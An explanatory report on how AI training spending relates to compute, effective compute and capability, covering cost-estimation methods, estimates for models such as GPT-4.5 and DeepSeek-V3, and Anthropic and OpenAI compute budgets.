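# AI training investment and capability timelines: what spending on text, image and video models buys

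## How training spending is linked to AI capability

AI training investment is the money developers spend on building AI models. The largest part pays for specialized chips and the equipment around them, because training a model takes an enormous amount of arithmetic. For more than a decade, models trained with more computing have tended to perform better, and companies have raised their budgets because they expect this to continue. Some forecasters also rely on this pattern when they use companies' planned spending to estimate when models will reach a new level of ability. The question is how much spending figures help with such estimates.

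### How developers train a model

Nearly all current models are neural networks, programs that pass data through many layers of simple units. Each connection between units has a strength, called its weight, and the weights determine what the network does with an input. An algorithm, rather than a programmer, sets the weights during training. It runs examples through the network, measures the error in the output and shifts each weight slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this over billions or trillions of examples.

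The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) divides training into two stages. In pre-training, developers expose the network to a vast and varied collection of text, images or audio to produce a base model with broad knowledge. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. In post-training, they adapt the base model to its uses by showing it worked examples or applying reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that people prefer or that a program can verify, such as a correct answer in mathematics. OpenAI's essay *Perplexity and Intelligence* describes the process more briefly as building a large computer, using it to pretrain a predictor, and then applying various techniques to draw out the predictor's latent abilities.

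The final training run produces the released model. Research and development compute covers this run and the experiments, failed attempts and generation of training data that come before it. In *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) estimate this total at between 1.2 and 4 times the compute of the final run, based on evidence from a few older models. After release, the developer pays for inference, which means running the trained model to produce output. Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, need more inference than models that answer at once.

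Computing is the largest expense because training takes so much arithmetic, and the chips that can do it are expensive and soon become outdated. For four well-known language models, the latest from 2023, Cottier and colleagues estimated that hardware accounted for 47–64% of the development cost, research staff (including their shares in the company) for 29–49%, and energy for only 2–6%. Although staff are also a large expense, a team does not have to grow tenfold to train a model with ten times the computing. Developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Bengio and colleagues.

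Two accounting terms, capital expenditure and amortized cost, cause much confusion about what a model costs to train. Capital expenditure, or capex, is spending on long-lived assets such as chips, data centers and power equipment. Amortized cost is the share of a machine's purchase price assigned to one training run, based on how much of the machine's useful life the run uses. Cottier and colleagues estimated that a chip loses about 28% of its value in a year as better ones come onto the market, and a run lasting a few months accounts for only part of that loss. They estimated that the hardware behind GPT-4, OpenAI's flagship model of 2023, cost $800 million to buy, while the amortized cost of the final training run, including energy, was $40 million. Both figures can be described as the cost of GPT-4, although the first is twenty times the second.

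### Training compute and effective compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, such as a single multiplication. Analysts often measure the capacity of a whole data center in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one H100, a chip Nvidia released in the early 2020s. The research organization Epoch AI estimates in its *Trends in AI* dashboard that Colossus 2 in Memphis, the largest known AI data center, has a capacity of about 1.5 million H100-equivalents.

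A model's capability depends on both the number of operations used to train it and how well the developer uses them. Algorithmic progress is improvement in methods that lets a model reach the same performance with less training compute. Examples include better network design, cleaner data and more efficient training procedures. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain from algorithmic progress since some reference date.

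In a hypothetical example, a developer rents 10,000 chips for 100 days at $2 per chip-hour, for a total of 24 million chip-hours and $48 million. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, the training compute is about 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If better methods have also cut the compute needed to reach a given score to a third of what it was at the reference date, the run's effective compute is three times as large, or roughly 10²⁶ FLOP. With the old methods and the same chips, matching the model would have cost $144 million.

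Nobody can measure effective compute directly. The developer can count the operations used in training, but the multiplier for algorithmic progress must be inferred from how models of different dates perform, and it can vary with the test and model size. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) derives one estimate of algorithmic progress from scores on many tests and reports that it is consistent with earlier work.

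### What text, image and video models learn to produce

A modality is a kind of input or output, such as text, image or video. Models for different modalities often use the same chips and similar networks, but they have different training targets.

A text model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. At each point in the training text, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and training raises the probability of the token that came next. The error, or loss, is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the correct token. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of 0.5 would have a loss of 0.69 (using natural logarithms), and one that always gave it 0.9 would have a loss of 0.11. Perplexity is the same quantity on another scale, so lower perplexity also means better prediction. To write, the model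 picks a token according to its probabilities, adds it to the text and predicts again.

Most image and video generators are diffusion models, which learn to remove noise, or random speckle, from pictures. In training, an algorithm adds a random amount of noise to a picture and the network estimates that noise, usually with a caption as a guide. The error is the difference between the estimate and the noise that was added. To generate a picture, the system starts from pure noise and applies the network repeatedly, removing a little noise each time, until an image that fits the caption remains. Video models work in much the same way on a block of frames, which the network has to clean up together so that objects move smoothly from one frame to the next. Many systems do all this on a compressed version of the picture to save computing.

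A text model learns a probability distribution over the next symbol in a sequence, whereas a diffusion model learns to correct a whole picture or clip. Training text contains proofs, programs and instructions, and a model that predicts such material well is partway to being able to produce it. A diffusion model lowers its error by getting visual appearance right. A dollar of training compute therefore buys something different for each type of model, although the division is not strict, since some image generators produce pictures token by token and some experimental text models use diffusion. The measures of success also differ. A picture seldom has one right answer, so developers of image and video models rely on human preference. An Arena rating is computed from people's choices between two models' outputs, on a scale like the Elo ratings of chess players.

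### Two measures of general capability

For text models, and for systems that act through text and code, two measures do most of the work in discussions of progress. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is Epoch AI's single score for a model, which Epoch AI's *Overview* describes as a combination of results on 41 benchmarks, or standard tests. Epoch AI builds it by estimating the capability of every model and the difficulty of every benchmark at once, from the pattern of which models score what on which tests. As Epoch AI's *Methodology* sets out, the expected score of a model with capability C on a benchmark with difficulty D is

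1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))),

where α says how sharply that benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. When capability equals difficulty, the expected score is 50%. On ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles, a model with an ECI of 140 should score about 25% and one with an ECI of 150 about 72%. The advantage of the index is continuity, since it can connect old models with new ones that no single test could compare. Its points have no natural meaning, however. Epoch AI fixes the scale by placing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and a gain of ten points corresponds to no particular amount of useful work.

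The time horizon is closer to a practical unit. It is the length of task, measured by how long skilled people take, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, times skilled people on a set of tasks, runs the model on the same tasks, and fits a curve of the model's success rate against the human time. The horizon is the point where the curve crosses the stated rate. It measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long a model can run unattended. The success rate is an average, so a model can reliably complete some tasks near its horizon and reliably fail others. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5, whose 50% horizon is about 2 hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and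 had mixed results on the rest.

METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR checks automatically whether the model has succeeded. By May 2026 the best models had reached the limit of what the suite could measure, and METR warned that it could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the evaluations in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published for METR in November, include much longer and more open-ended tasks.

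### From dollars to automated work

Predicting AI capabilities from training spending depends on several steps. Spending buys computing power, which combines with better methods to give effective compute. More effective compute yields more capable models, which can take over some knowledge work, meaning paid work done mainly by handling information, such as programming, analysis, design and writing. The evidence for each step is separate, and any step can weaken while the others hold.

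The step from spending to computing power is the easiest to check because chips have prices. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of training has risen 3.5-fold a year and that, since 2023, a dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49% more performance each year. Together, these rates imply that training compute grows about 5.2-fold a year, close to the fivefold yearly growth that Epoch AI finds for frontier language models since 2020. The match is only rough because the estimates cover somewhat different periods. Performance per dollar also rose unevenly, hardly changing until mid-2024 and then roughly doubling as buyers switched to Nvidia's next generation of chips. A budget that doubles in a year may therefore buy little more than double the computing power.

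The effective compute a developer gets from its computing budget depends on how it divides its machines between research, training and inference, and on how fast its methods improve. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* summarizes an 11-week METR investigation, which found that from October 2025, benchmark results for the models of Anthropic, the developer of Claude, improved at about 1.9 times their earlier rate (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason, and attributed most of the speed-up to AI's own help with the research. A forecaster who followed only the company's training compute would therefore have missed the change. Outsiders cannot fully check the finding, because it was measured on Anthropic's own version of the ECI, and the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found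 most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

Scaling laws are fitted formulas that predict a model's error from its size, data and training compute. They help link effective compute to capability, but error is only an indirect measure of usefulness. On a test set of its own code, OpenAI reports a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began to solve open problems in mathematics. It adds that nobody could have known beforehand which abilities would appear at which loss. Reasoning at length also improves what a model can do without lowering its prediction error. By Epoch AI's figures, the best ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, against 6 points a year for models that do not reason. Some of that gain took extra compute in post-training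 and at inference, which a count of pre-training compute leaves out.

The evidence is thinnest on how capability translates into automated work. METR cautions that an AI with an eight-hour horizon could not necessarily do a professional's day of work. The people it times are new to the task, like freelance contractors, while employees draw on years of context. Most jobs also involve other people and results that no program can score. Performance is uneven even inside an AI company. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that by October 2026 the company's agents (models that carry out a task with software tools) completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing the code that serves models to users. Tasks that require judgment seem even harder for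 models. Newsroom America reports that when METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful.

Spending is still attractive as a guide because it becomes visible early. A gigawatt-scale data center takes about two years to build, and Epoch AI expects one of Meta's sites, Hyperion, to hold 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028. Observers can therefore make a rough estimate of the computing power available in 2028 well before anyone trains a model on it. To predict when a capability will arrive, they also need to know how much effective compute it requires. If effective compute grew fifteenfold a year, a hundredfold increase would take about 1.7 years and a ten-thousandfold increase about 3.4. Budgets help observers estimate the growth rate, but not how large an increase a given kind of work would need.

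## What it costs to develop a frontier model

Developers seldom publish what a model cost to train, so most available figures are outsiders' estimates. Careful estimates for the same model can differ several-fold, because one analyst counts only the value the chips lose during the final training run while another counts rent, experiments and salaries. Cottier and colleagues set out three costing methods and applied them to frontier models, which they define as models that ranked among the ten largest by training compute at release. The choice of method matters most when comparing an old model with a new one.

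### Three ways to cost a model

The amortized method charges the final run for electricity and for the value its chips lose while it lasts. Cottier and colleagues start from the price of a chip together with its share of the server and the network. They assume that its value falls by 0.14 orders of magnitude a year, the rate at which newer chips had been improving on performance per dollar. A chip that is already a year old when training begins therefore counts at about 72% of its price. The hardware cost of the run is then roughly

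V × (H ÷ 8,760) × 0.14 × ln 10,

where V is the value of one chip at the start of training, H is the number of chip-hours (chips multiplied by hours), and 8,760 is the number of hours in a year. Since 0.14 × ln 10 is about 0.32, a chip that spends a whole year on the run costs the run 32% of its starting value. That is slightly more than the 28% it would really lose, because the formula treats a curved decline as a straight line, but for a run of a few months the difference is small. For electricity, they multiply the chips' rated power by the share of it that chips typically draw, by an allowance for cooling and distribution, by the chip-hours and by the price of power.

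The cloud method is much simpler. It multiplies the chip-hours by the price of renting the same chip from a cloud company. This price already includes energy and networking, so the analyst needs no separate estimate of either (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024, *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?*). The results are on average about twice those of the amortized method.

The factor of two arises because rent covers expenses that the amortized formula leaves out. Suppose a new chip costs $30,000 with its share of the server and network (an invented but plausible price). Under the amortized method it loses about $9,700 in a year of use, or $1.10 an hour, and electricity adds some cents to that. A customer might pay $2 an hour to rent the same chip, because the rent also has to cover the building, staff, idle hours, borrowing costs and the cloud company's profit. Cottier and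 colleagues prefer the amortized figure because most leading developers own their hardware or have private agreements that are probably priced below the public rate, though for a developer that rents, the rent is the real expense.

Outsiders often have an estimate of a model's training compute but no record of its chip-hours. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, convert FLOP into dollars as follows:

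cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × utilization × 3,600) × price per chip-hour.

Peak FLOP per second is a chip's maximum speed, and utilization is the fraction of that speed that training achieves in practice. The estimates below assume Nvidia's H800 chip, which has a peak of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, with 15–35% utilization in pre-training and a price of $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. With values in the middle of both ranges (23% and $2.12), a run of 10²⁵ FLOP takes about 12 million chip-hours and costs $26 million. It costs $56 million with the lowest utilization and highest price, and $12 million with the highest utilization and lowest price. Analysts who agree on a model's training compute could therefore still differ almost fivefold on its cost.

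Reinforcement learning makes training costs harder to estimate. Much of it consists of generating answers for the algorithm to grade, which uses chips less efficiently than pre-training does. Denain and Wu put utilization in this stage at 5–20% in the body of their article and at 1–10% in its appendix. The geometric midpoint of the first range is about three times that of the second, so using the appendix's range about triples the estimated cost of the stage. This difference mattered little when post-training was a small addition to a large pre-training run, but it matters more for reasoning models.

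The third method covers the full cost of development. Cottier and colleagues applied it to only four models: GPT-3, OPT-175B (Meta's attempt to replicate GPT-3), GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra. They scaled up the chip-hours of the final run to allow for experiments and failed attempts, then added the pay of research staff. To estimate that pay, they counted the contributors listed on each model's paper. For three of the models they assumed that a typical contributor spent 20% of a full-time year on the model, with a range of 5% to 80%, and they put median annual pay at $330,000, including shares. On these assumptions, a paper with 1,000 names represents 200 full-time employees and $66 million in annual pay.

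The staff figure is the least certain part of the estimate because it includes employees' equity, which Cottier and colleagues warn is hard to value in a young private company. Without equity, the figure falls from 29–49% of the total to 19–33%. More recent accounts suggest that staff now make up a smaller share of spending. Epoch AI compiled the published accounts of two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, which listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. Staff accounted for about 15% of MiniMax's expenses in the first nine months of 2025 and 23% of Z.ai's in the first half of the year, while research and development compute accounted for 45% and 59%. These are percentages of all company spending, including marketing and serving users, so they are not strictly comparable with the earlier ones.

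### GPT-4.5 and other large runs

GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in early 2025, is a good case for the cloud method because OpenAI rented its computing and the physical evidence about the training run is better than the evidence on how many FLOP it used. Epoch AI estimated the size of the cluster from satellite images of Microsoft's data center in Goodyear, Arizona, and from another analyst's estimate. It thinks the run probably began in May 2024 and ended in September. The cost is the size of the cluster multiplied by the length of the run and the rental price. Epoch AI gives a low and a high value for each of these, and puts the chance that the true value is below the low one at 10%, and the chance that it is above the high one at 10%.

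| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips (H100s) | 40,000 | 63,000 | 100,000 |
| Duration in days | 90 | 122 | 165 |
| Price per chip-hour | $1.50 | $2.12 | $3.00 |
| Chip-hours | 86 million | 185 million | 396 million |
| Cost | $130 million | $392 million | $1.19 billion |

The middle column uses geometric midpoints, each the square root of the product of the low and high values. They suit a calculation in which errors multiply, because a cluster half as large as expected is then as far from the middle as one twice as large. The figure of about $400 million depends partly on this choice, since ordinary averages of the same ranges would give $482 million.

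The range between the two outer columns overstates the uncertainty, because a small cluster, a short run and a low price are unlikely to have occurred together. If the three errors are independent and symmetrical on a log scale, there is an 80% chance that the cost was between about $205 million and $750 million. This range is still wide, even though the run is one of the best-documented large runs of its time.

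The estimates for earlier models are much lower. Cottier and colleagues put the amortized cost of the final training run at $40 million for GPT-4 and $30 million for Gemini Ultra, the most expensive publicly announced runs up to the end of 2023. The Gemini Ultra figure is less certain because Google trained the model on its own TPU chips, which it does not sell. Cottier and colleagues had to estimate what those chips cost to make, whereas they could use market prices for GPT-4. Production costs exclude the chip seller's profit, so this method makes training look cheaper for a company that designs its own chips than for one that buys from Nvidia.

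Epoch AI has estimated that Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, cost about $490 million, more than GPT-4.5. The *International AI Safety Report* gives a similar figure of roughly $500 million. Costs therefore appear to have risen about twelvefold from GPT-4's $40 million in little more than two years, but part of such a rise can come from a change in how the cost is estimated. GPT-4.5's $392 million is a rental cost. If the usual factor of two applies, its amortized cost was nearer $200 million, about five times GPT-4's rather than ten.

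These figures are all estimates, because OpenAI, Google and xAI have not published the chip-hours or contract prices needed to confirm them. There appear to be no public estimates for the closed models of 2026, so the named training runs at the top of the range are already more than a year old.

### How fast the cost of a run is growing

Cottier and colleagues found that the amortized cost of frontier runs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016, with a 90% confidence interval of 2.0 to 2.9. Estimates based on rental prices and on hardware purchase prices both showed 2.5-fold growth. The choice of method affects the estimated cost far more than its growth rate, as long as the analyst uses the same method throughout. Epoch AI, whose researchers led that work, reports 3.5-fold annual growth on its dashboard, which is above the 2024 paper's interval.

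Different samples probably explain most of the gap. The 2024 paper covers 41 models of every kind from late 2015 to the end of 2023, including the game-playing program AlphaZero and the image generator DALL-E. The more recent dashboard presents its cost figure beside a trend in training compute that covers only frontier language models since 2020. Excluding models trained on Google's TPU chips also has a large effect. When Cottier and colleagues did this, growth rose to about threefold a year, with an interval of 2.4 to 3.7 that includes the dashboard's rate. The two published rates are therefore less contradictory than they look, although the dashboard gives no interval.

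The difference still matters when extrapolating. Over two years, 2.4-fold annual growth multiplies the cost by 5.8 and 3.5-fold growth by 12.3. Starting from GPT-4's $40 million in March 2023, the slower rate gives $230 million in early 2025 and the faster one $490 million. GPT-4.5, released at about that time, had a rental cost of $392 million, which is closer to the faster projection, but its amortized equivalent of roughly $200 million is close to the slower one. An analyst who compared the rental cost with GPT-4's figure without converting it would see an acceleration that the evidence does not support.

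The gap between the two projections widens by the start of 2027, when Cottier and colleagues extrapolated that a single training run would cost about $1 billion. The faster growth rate would give nearly $5 billion. Industry claims have sometimes exceeded both projections. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, claimed in 2024 that developers would spend close to $1 billion on a single run that year. The central cost estimate for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI trained that year, is well under half that amount, and $1 billion is outside the estimate's 80% range.

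### Final runs and the research around them

The cost of a final run also leaves out most of what a developer spends on research and development compute. According to Epoch AI, which relied on press reports of accounts OpenAI showed investors in 2024, the company spent $3 billion that year on training compute and $1.8 billion on inference. The accounts also listed $1 billion for research compute, a cost OpenAI was spreading over several years. Epoch AI assumed two years, which puts actual spending on research compute in 2024 at $2 billion and total research and development compute, including training, at $5 billion.

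Epoch AI then estimated the cost of the final training runs for the models OpenAI released or announced from early 2024 to early 2025, including GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and the first reasoning models. The runs cost about $480 million, or 9.6% of the $5 billion research and development total, and GPT-4.5 accounts for most of that. The 9.6% is a rough estimate, since the 80% range for GPT-4.5's cost alone corresponds to 4% to 15% of the total. The total is also uncertain because the documents date from September 2024 and include projections for the last quarter. If OpenAI was spreading its research costs over three years instead of two, the share would fall to 8%.

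To see whether OpenAI was unusual, Denain and Wu looked at MiniMax and Z.ai. Both companies had to disclose their compute spending before going public, and both publish most of their models, which makes training compute easier to estimate. Denain and Wu compared each company's compute spending over a year with the cost of the final training runs for models released in the twelve months starting one quarter later, since a company pays for a model some months before releasing it. They calculated the cost of the runs 50,000 times with different values for utilization and price. Each time, they used the same values for all of a company's models, because a mistaken market price would affect all its runs in the same direction and the errors would not cancel out.

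Final training runs took 22.6% of research and development compute spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai. Denain and Wu say the error bars are wide, but they give an interval only for MiniMax without its video models, with a median of 12.2% and a 90% chance that the true value is between 6.4% and 23.5%. They say this version is too low because the total still includes research for the video models. Z.ai's share could be too high, because the $216 million it disclosed covers only computing from outside suppliers and would leave out any research done on its own machines.

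All three percentages measure spending, not computation. Experiments use chips less fully than a large final run does, because jobs fail, researchers stop to find errors and machines sit idle between tests. A dollar spent on experiments therefore buys less computation, so the final run's share of total FLOP is probably higher than its share of spending.

Even so, the figures are hard to reconcile with the older assumption that development takes 1.2 to 4 times the compute of the final run. A share of 9.6% puts the total at more than ten times the final runs, and MiniMax's 22.6% puts it at more than four times. One reason is that Cottier and colleagues were estimating the cost of developing one particular model, whereas a company's annual total also includes abandoned projects and research that may only help a later model. They also had to rely on evidence from GPT-3, OPT-175B and BLOOM, all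 from 2022 or earlier, and on information about Meta's computing infrastructure. Developers may now do more research around each run. Multiplying the cost of a current company's final run by four would probably understate its research budget.

When the largest training run takes up a low share of a company's research and development budget, the cost of that run can rise faster than total spending for a while. With $5 billion for research and development in 2024, OpenAI could have cut back on experiments and paid for a run several times as expensive as GPT-4.5's, if it could have brought enough chips together in one place. The cost of the largest run can also grow more slowly than total spending when researchers find that experiments or reinforcement learning offer a better return than more pre-training.

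### The objection from DeepSeek-V3

The best-known challenge to these high figures came from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. In December 2024 it reported that the final training of its DeepSeek-V3 model had taken 2.788 million hours of H800 chip time, which would cost $5.6 million at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. By DeepSeek's own tests, the model performed about as well as the leading closed models of the time. If $5.6 million was enough, most of the hundreds of millions of dollars that American companies were spending might have been unnecessary.

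DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure is a normal rental calculation, which multiplies chip-hours by an hourly price, and the price it uses is close to the middle of Epoch AI's range for GPT-4.5. The two models' costs differ because GPT-4.5 used about 66 times as many chip-hours, on the central estimate. DeepSeek trained a strong model with very little computing, whichever accounting method is used.

The usual reply is that people compared the figure with the wrong thing. According to DeepSeek's technical report, the figure leaves out earlier research and experiments on the model's design, algorithms and data. If the final run took the same share of research and development compute as at OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai, all of that compute would have cost between $25 million and $58 million. The figure also leaves out staff and the purchase of hardware. DeepSeek used 2,048 chips for the run, and at the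 invented price of $30,000 each from the earlier example, buying them would have cost about $61 million. Spending by the two Chinese companies with public accounts also suggests that developing a model costs much more than its final run. Over their respective twelve-month periods, MiniMax spent $141 million on research and development compute and Z.ai spent at least $216 million.

This reply answers the claim that anybody with $5.6 million could have built DeepSeek-V3, but it doesn't close the gap with the American companies. Even $216 million is less than a twentieth of what OpenAI spent on research and development compute in 2024. Denain and Wu suggest one explanation: if the leader spends most of its money finding out what works, a follower can avoid much of that expense by reading publications, studying the leader's models or training on their output. The follower would then spend less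 in total, with a larger share going to final training runs.

Their own data only weakly support this explanation. MiniMax's share was higher than OpenAI's, as the explanation predicts, and Anthropic has accused MiniMax of extracting more than 13 million exchanges from Claude to train its models. But Z.ai is also a follower, and its share was close to OpenAI's. Estimates for three companies, with wide error bars, cannot settle the matter. If the explanation is right, though, low-cost models such as DeepSeek-V3 show how quickly a level of capability becomes cheap once somebody has reached it. They are less informative about the cost of reaching it first, which forecasters need to know for capabilities that no model yet has.

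### Total compute spending at Anthropic and OpenAI

Until late 2026, outsiders had to estimate the compute budgets of the leading American developers from leaks and press reports. Anthropic became an exception in October, when it published a prospectus for selling its shares on the stock market. *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) followed on November 17. Such a filing is better evidence than leaked projections because the company is legally liable for false statements in it, although auditors have not checked the third-quarter accounts.

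Anthropic spent $2.33 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2025 and $8.95 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, which draws on the original filing. The first amendment extended the figures to September, and CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* reports $18.81 billion for the first nine months of 2026. Subtracting the first half gives about $9.9 billion for the third quarter. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* gives a similar figure of nearly $10 billion for the quarter, compared with $433 million for all of 2023.

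| Period | Anthropic's spending on compute | Average per quarter |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $0.43 billion | $0.11 billion |
| January–June 2025 | $2.33 billion | $1.2 billion |
| July–September 2025 | about $2.05 billion | $2.05 billion |
| January–June 2026 | $8.95 billion | $4.5 billion |
| July–September 2026 | about $9.9 billion | $9.9 billion |

Two reports imply that spending in the third quarter of 2025 was about $2.05 billion. CNN Chile reports that third-quarter spending in 2026 was 382% higher than a year before, which gives that figure. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* reports that spending over the first nine months of 2026 rose by $14.4 billion, or 329%, which puts the same period of 2025 at about $4.4 billion. Subtracting the first half of 2025 gives roughly the same third-quarter figure.

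The filing confirms that Anthropic's compute spending is growing very fast. Epoch AI calculates that it has grown fourfold a year since 2023, and the latest year-on-year comparison is closer to fivefold. The filing also supports Epoch AI's earlier estimate, based on press reports of the company's projections, which put 2025 compute spending at $6.8 billion, with $4.1 billion for research and development and $2.7 billion for inference. Anthropic had spent $4.4 billion by September, so the estimate would leave $2.4 billion for the last quarter, a plausible continuation of the trend.

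Anthropic manages its computing as one pool and does not disclose how much goes to training. Tom's Hardware estimated the amount by subtracting the cost of serving paying customers and the most that free use of Claude could have cost. That left at least $5.93 billion, or 66% of computing spending, for training, research and internal use of its models in the first half of 2026. A year earlier, the remainder was at least $1.20 billion, or about half, so spending on making models grew faster than the total. Although the estimate is a minimum, it includes employees' use of Claude, some of which is unrelated to developing models.

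The $5.93 billion also gives a rough idea of what final runs might cost in 2026. If they took between 9.6% and 22.6% of that amount, as at the three companies with estimates, Anthropic spent $0.6 billion to $1.3 billion on them in six months, divided among all the models it was preparing. The shares come from other companies and earlier years, so the result is only an order-of-magnitude estimate. It does show that a $1 billion run would now take up a fairly modest part of a leading developer's annual budget.

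The evidence for OpenAI is weaker because the company has no public prospectus; it filed for a stock-market listing confidentially, according to Tom's Hardware. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's compute spending is growing threefold a year. The 2024 figures add up to $6.8 billion, or $5.8 billion if research costs count only as they appeared in OpenAI's accounts. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by capefearadvisors, cites leaked audited accounts for 2025 that the writer Ed Zitron published and the *Financial Times* verified. They show costs of $34 billion, close to half of which went to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest supplier of computing. This suggests that OpenAI spent about $17 billion on computing, but the estimate is loose because some of the payments to Microsoft may have been for other things and OpenAI has other suppliers.

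An increase in OpenAI's spending from $6.8 billion in 2024 to $17 billion a year later would be 2.5-fold growth, somewhat below Epoch AI's figure of threefold. If the spending then tripled in 2026, it would reach about $50 billion, but this extrapolates from a rough starting figure and no published accounts confirm it. Anthropic's third-quarter spending corresponds to almost $40 billion a year, which is not far behind by this estimate. The gap used to be wider, since Epoch AI judges that Anthropic had significantly less computing capacity than OpenAI at the end of 2025. OpenAI has disclosed the total electric power capacity of its data centers, which Epoch AI converts to about 1.7 million H100-equivalents.

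Spending can grow faster than computing power. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's operating expenses rose from $10.6 billion in the second quarter to $17.5 billion in the third, and that the company blamed expensive short-term computing for much of its return to an operating loss. According to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026), Anthropic spent $5.0 billion in the quarter, about half of its compute bill, on capacity rented at short notice for significantly higher prices than under its long-term contracts. Some of the 382% rise in spending therefore paid for a higher price per chip rather than more computing power.

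## How money becomes effective compute

Over several years, a dollar has bought more and more computing, though a shortage can raise the price of rented chips for a few months. Frontier training compute has therefore grown faster than its cost. It has grown fivefold a year, with a 90% interval of fourfold to sixfold according to Epoch AI. Effective compute has grown even faster because methods have also improved.

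### Where the fivefold growth comes from

Cost grew 3.5-fold a year and chip performance per dollar grew 1.49-fold, which together roughly account for the growth in compute (3.5 × 1.49 is about 5.2). The close match is partly luck, because the compute trend starts in 2020, while the price-performance figure covers chips sold from early 2023 to the end of 2025. The calculation is reasonable over several years but unreliable for any single year, because performance per dollar improved unevenly. Epoch AI found that within those three years it rose only 6% a year until mid-2024 and then roughly doubled each year. If costs had risen at a steady 3.5-fold a year, compute would have grown 3.7-fold a year in the first part of the period and sevenfold a year in the second.

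The figure of 1.49 also describes an average buyer. Epoch AI divides the peak performance of all the AI chips sold in a quarter by what buyers paid for them. Most of that money went to Nvidia's chips, so the result mostly reflects those. At the prices Epoch AI uses, a dollar spent on Google's TPU v6e chip buys about 2.5 times the peak performance of a dollar spent on Nvidia's GB300. Part of the difference is profit margin, since Google pays its manufacturing partners and Nvidia's customers pay Nvidia. The measure also adjusts for numerical precision, so a chip that runs twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit numbers gets the same score for both. It therefore leaves out the gain from switching to 8-bit training, which can give a developer up to twice the FLOP from the same chip.

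Epoch AI has also divided the growth by its physical causes, using the ten largest models at each date since 2018.

| | Growth per year | 10th to 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips in a run | 1.69× | 1.50–1.91× |
| Length of the run | 1.53× | 1.37–1.71× |
| Speed of each chip | 1.41× | 1.36–1.48× |
| Training compute, estimated directly | 4.17× | 3.74–4.62× |

The growth rates of the three components multiply to only 3.6-fold a year, because Epoch AI knows only one or two of the components for many models. For models with complete records, the product grows 4.27-fold a year, in line with the direct estimate. On a logarithmic scale, more chips account for about 40% of the growth, longer runs for a third, and faster chips for the rest. The total is below fivefold mainly because this sample is wider and starts earlier than the one behind that figure.

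Chip-hours per run have thus grown about 2.6-fold a year (1.69 × 1.53). A developer pays for chip-hours whether they come from more chips or longer runs, but doubling the number of chips requires buying or renting a second cluster, while doubling the length of a run only requires using the first cluster for longer. Longer runs have let training compute grow faster than clusters, but a company that wants to release new models can't keep lengthening its runs indefinitely.

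### The limit on run length

Since 2020 the training time of frontier language models has grown by about 1.4-fold a year, according to Epoch AI. The growth should stop because of an opportunity cost that Epoch AI's *The Longest Training Run* sets out. Suppose a developer wants the best possible model by a fixed release date and has to choose when to start training. An early start gives the run more time, but it commits the developer to the chips and methods available on that day. A later start gives it better chips and methods, with less time to use them. For a given budget, the effective compute of the run is proportional to

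L × e^(−gL),

where L is the length of the run in years and g is the continuous growth rate of hardware and methods combined. This is largest when L = 1/g.

With methods improving threefold a year and hardware 1.35-fold, g is ln 3 + ln 1.35, or about 1.40, and the best run length is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. Epoch AI's interval for this length is 6.1 to 14.2 months. On current trends, frontier runs would reach this length around May 2027, with an interval of August 2025 to September 2029. GPT-4.5 fits this schedule, since its run lasted about four months on the central estimate. If run lengths grew 1.4-fold a year from its release in early 2025, they would reach 8.6 months in mid-2027.

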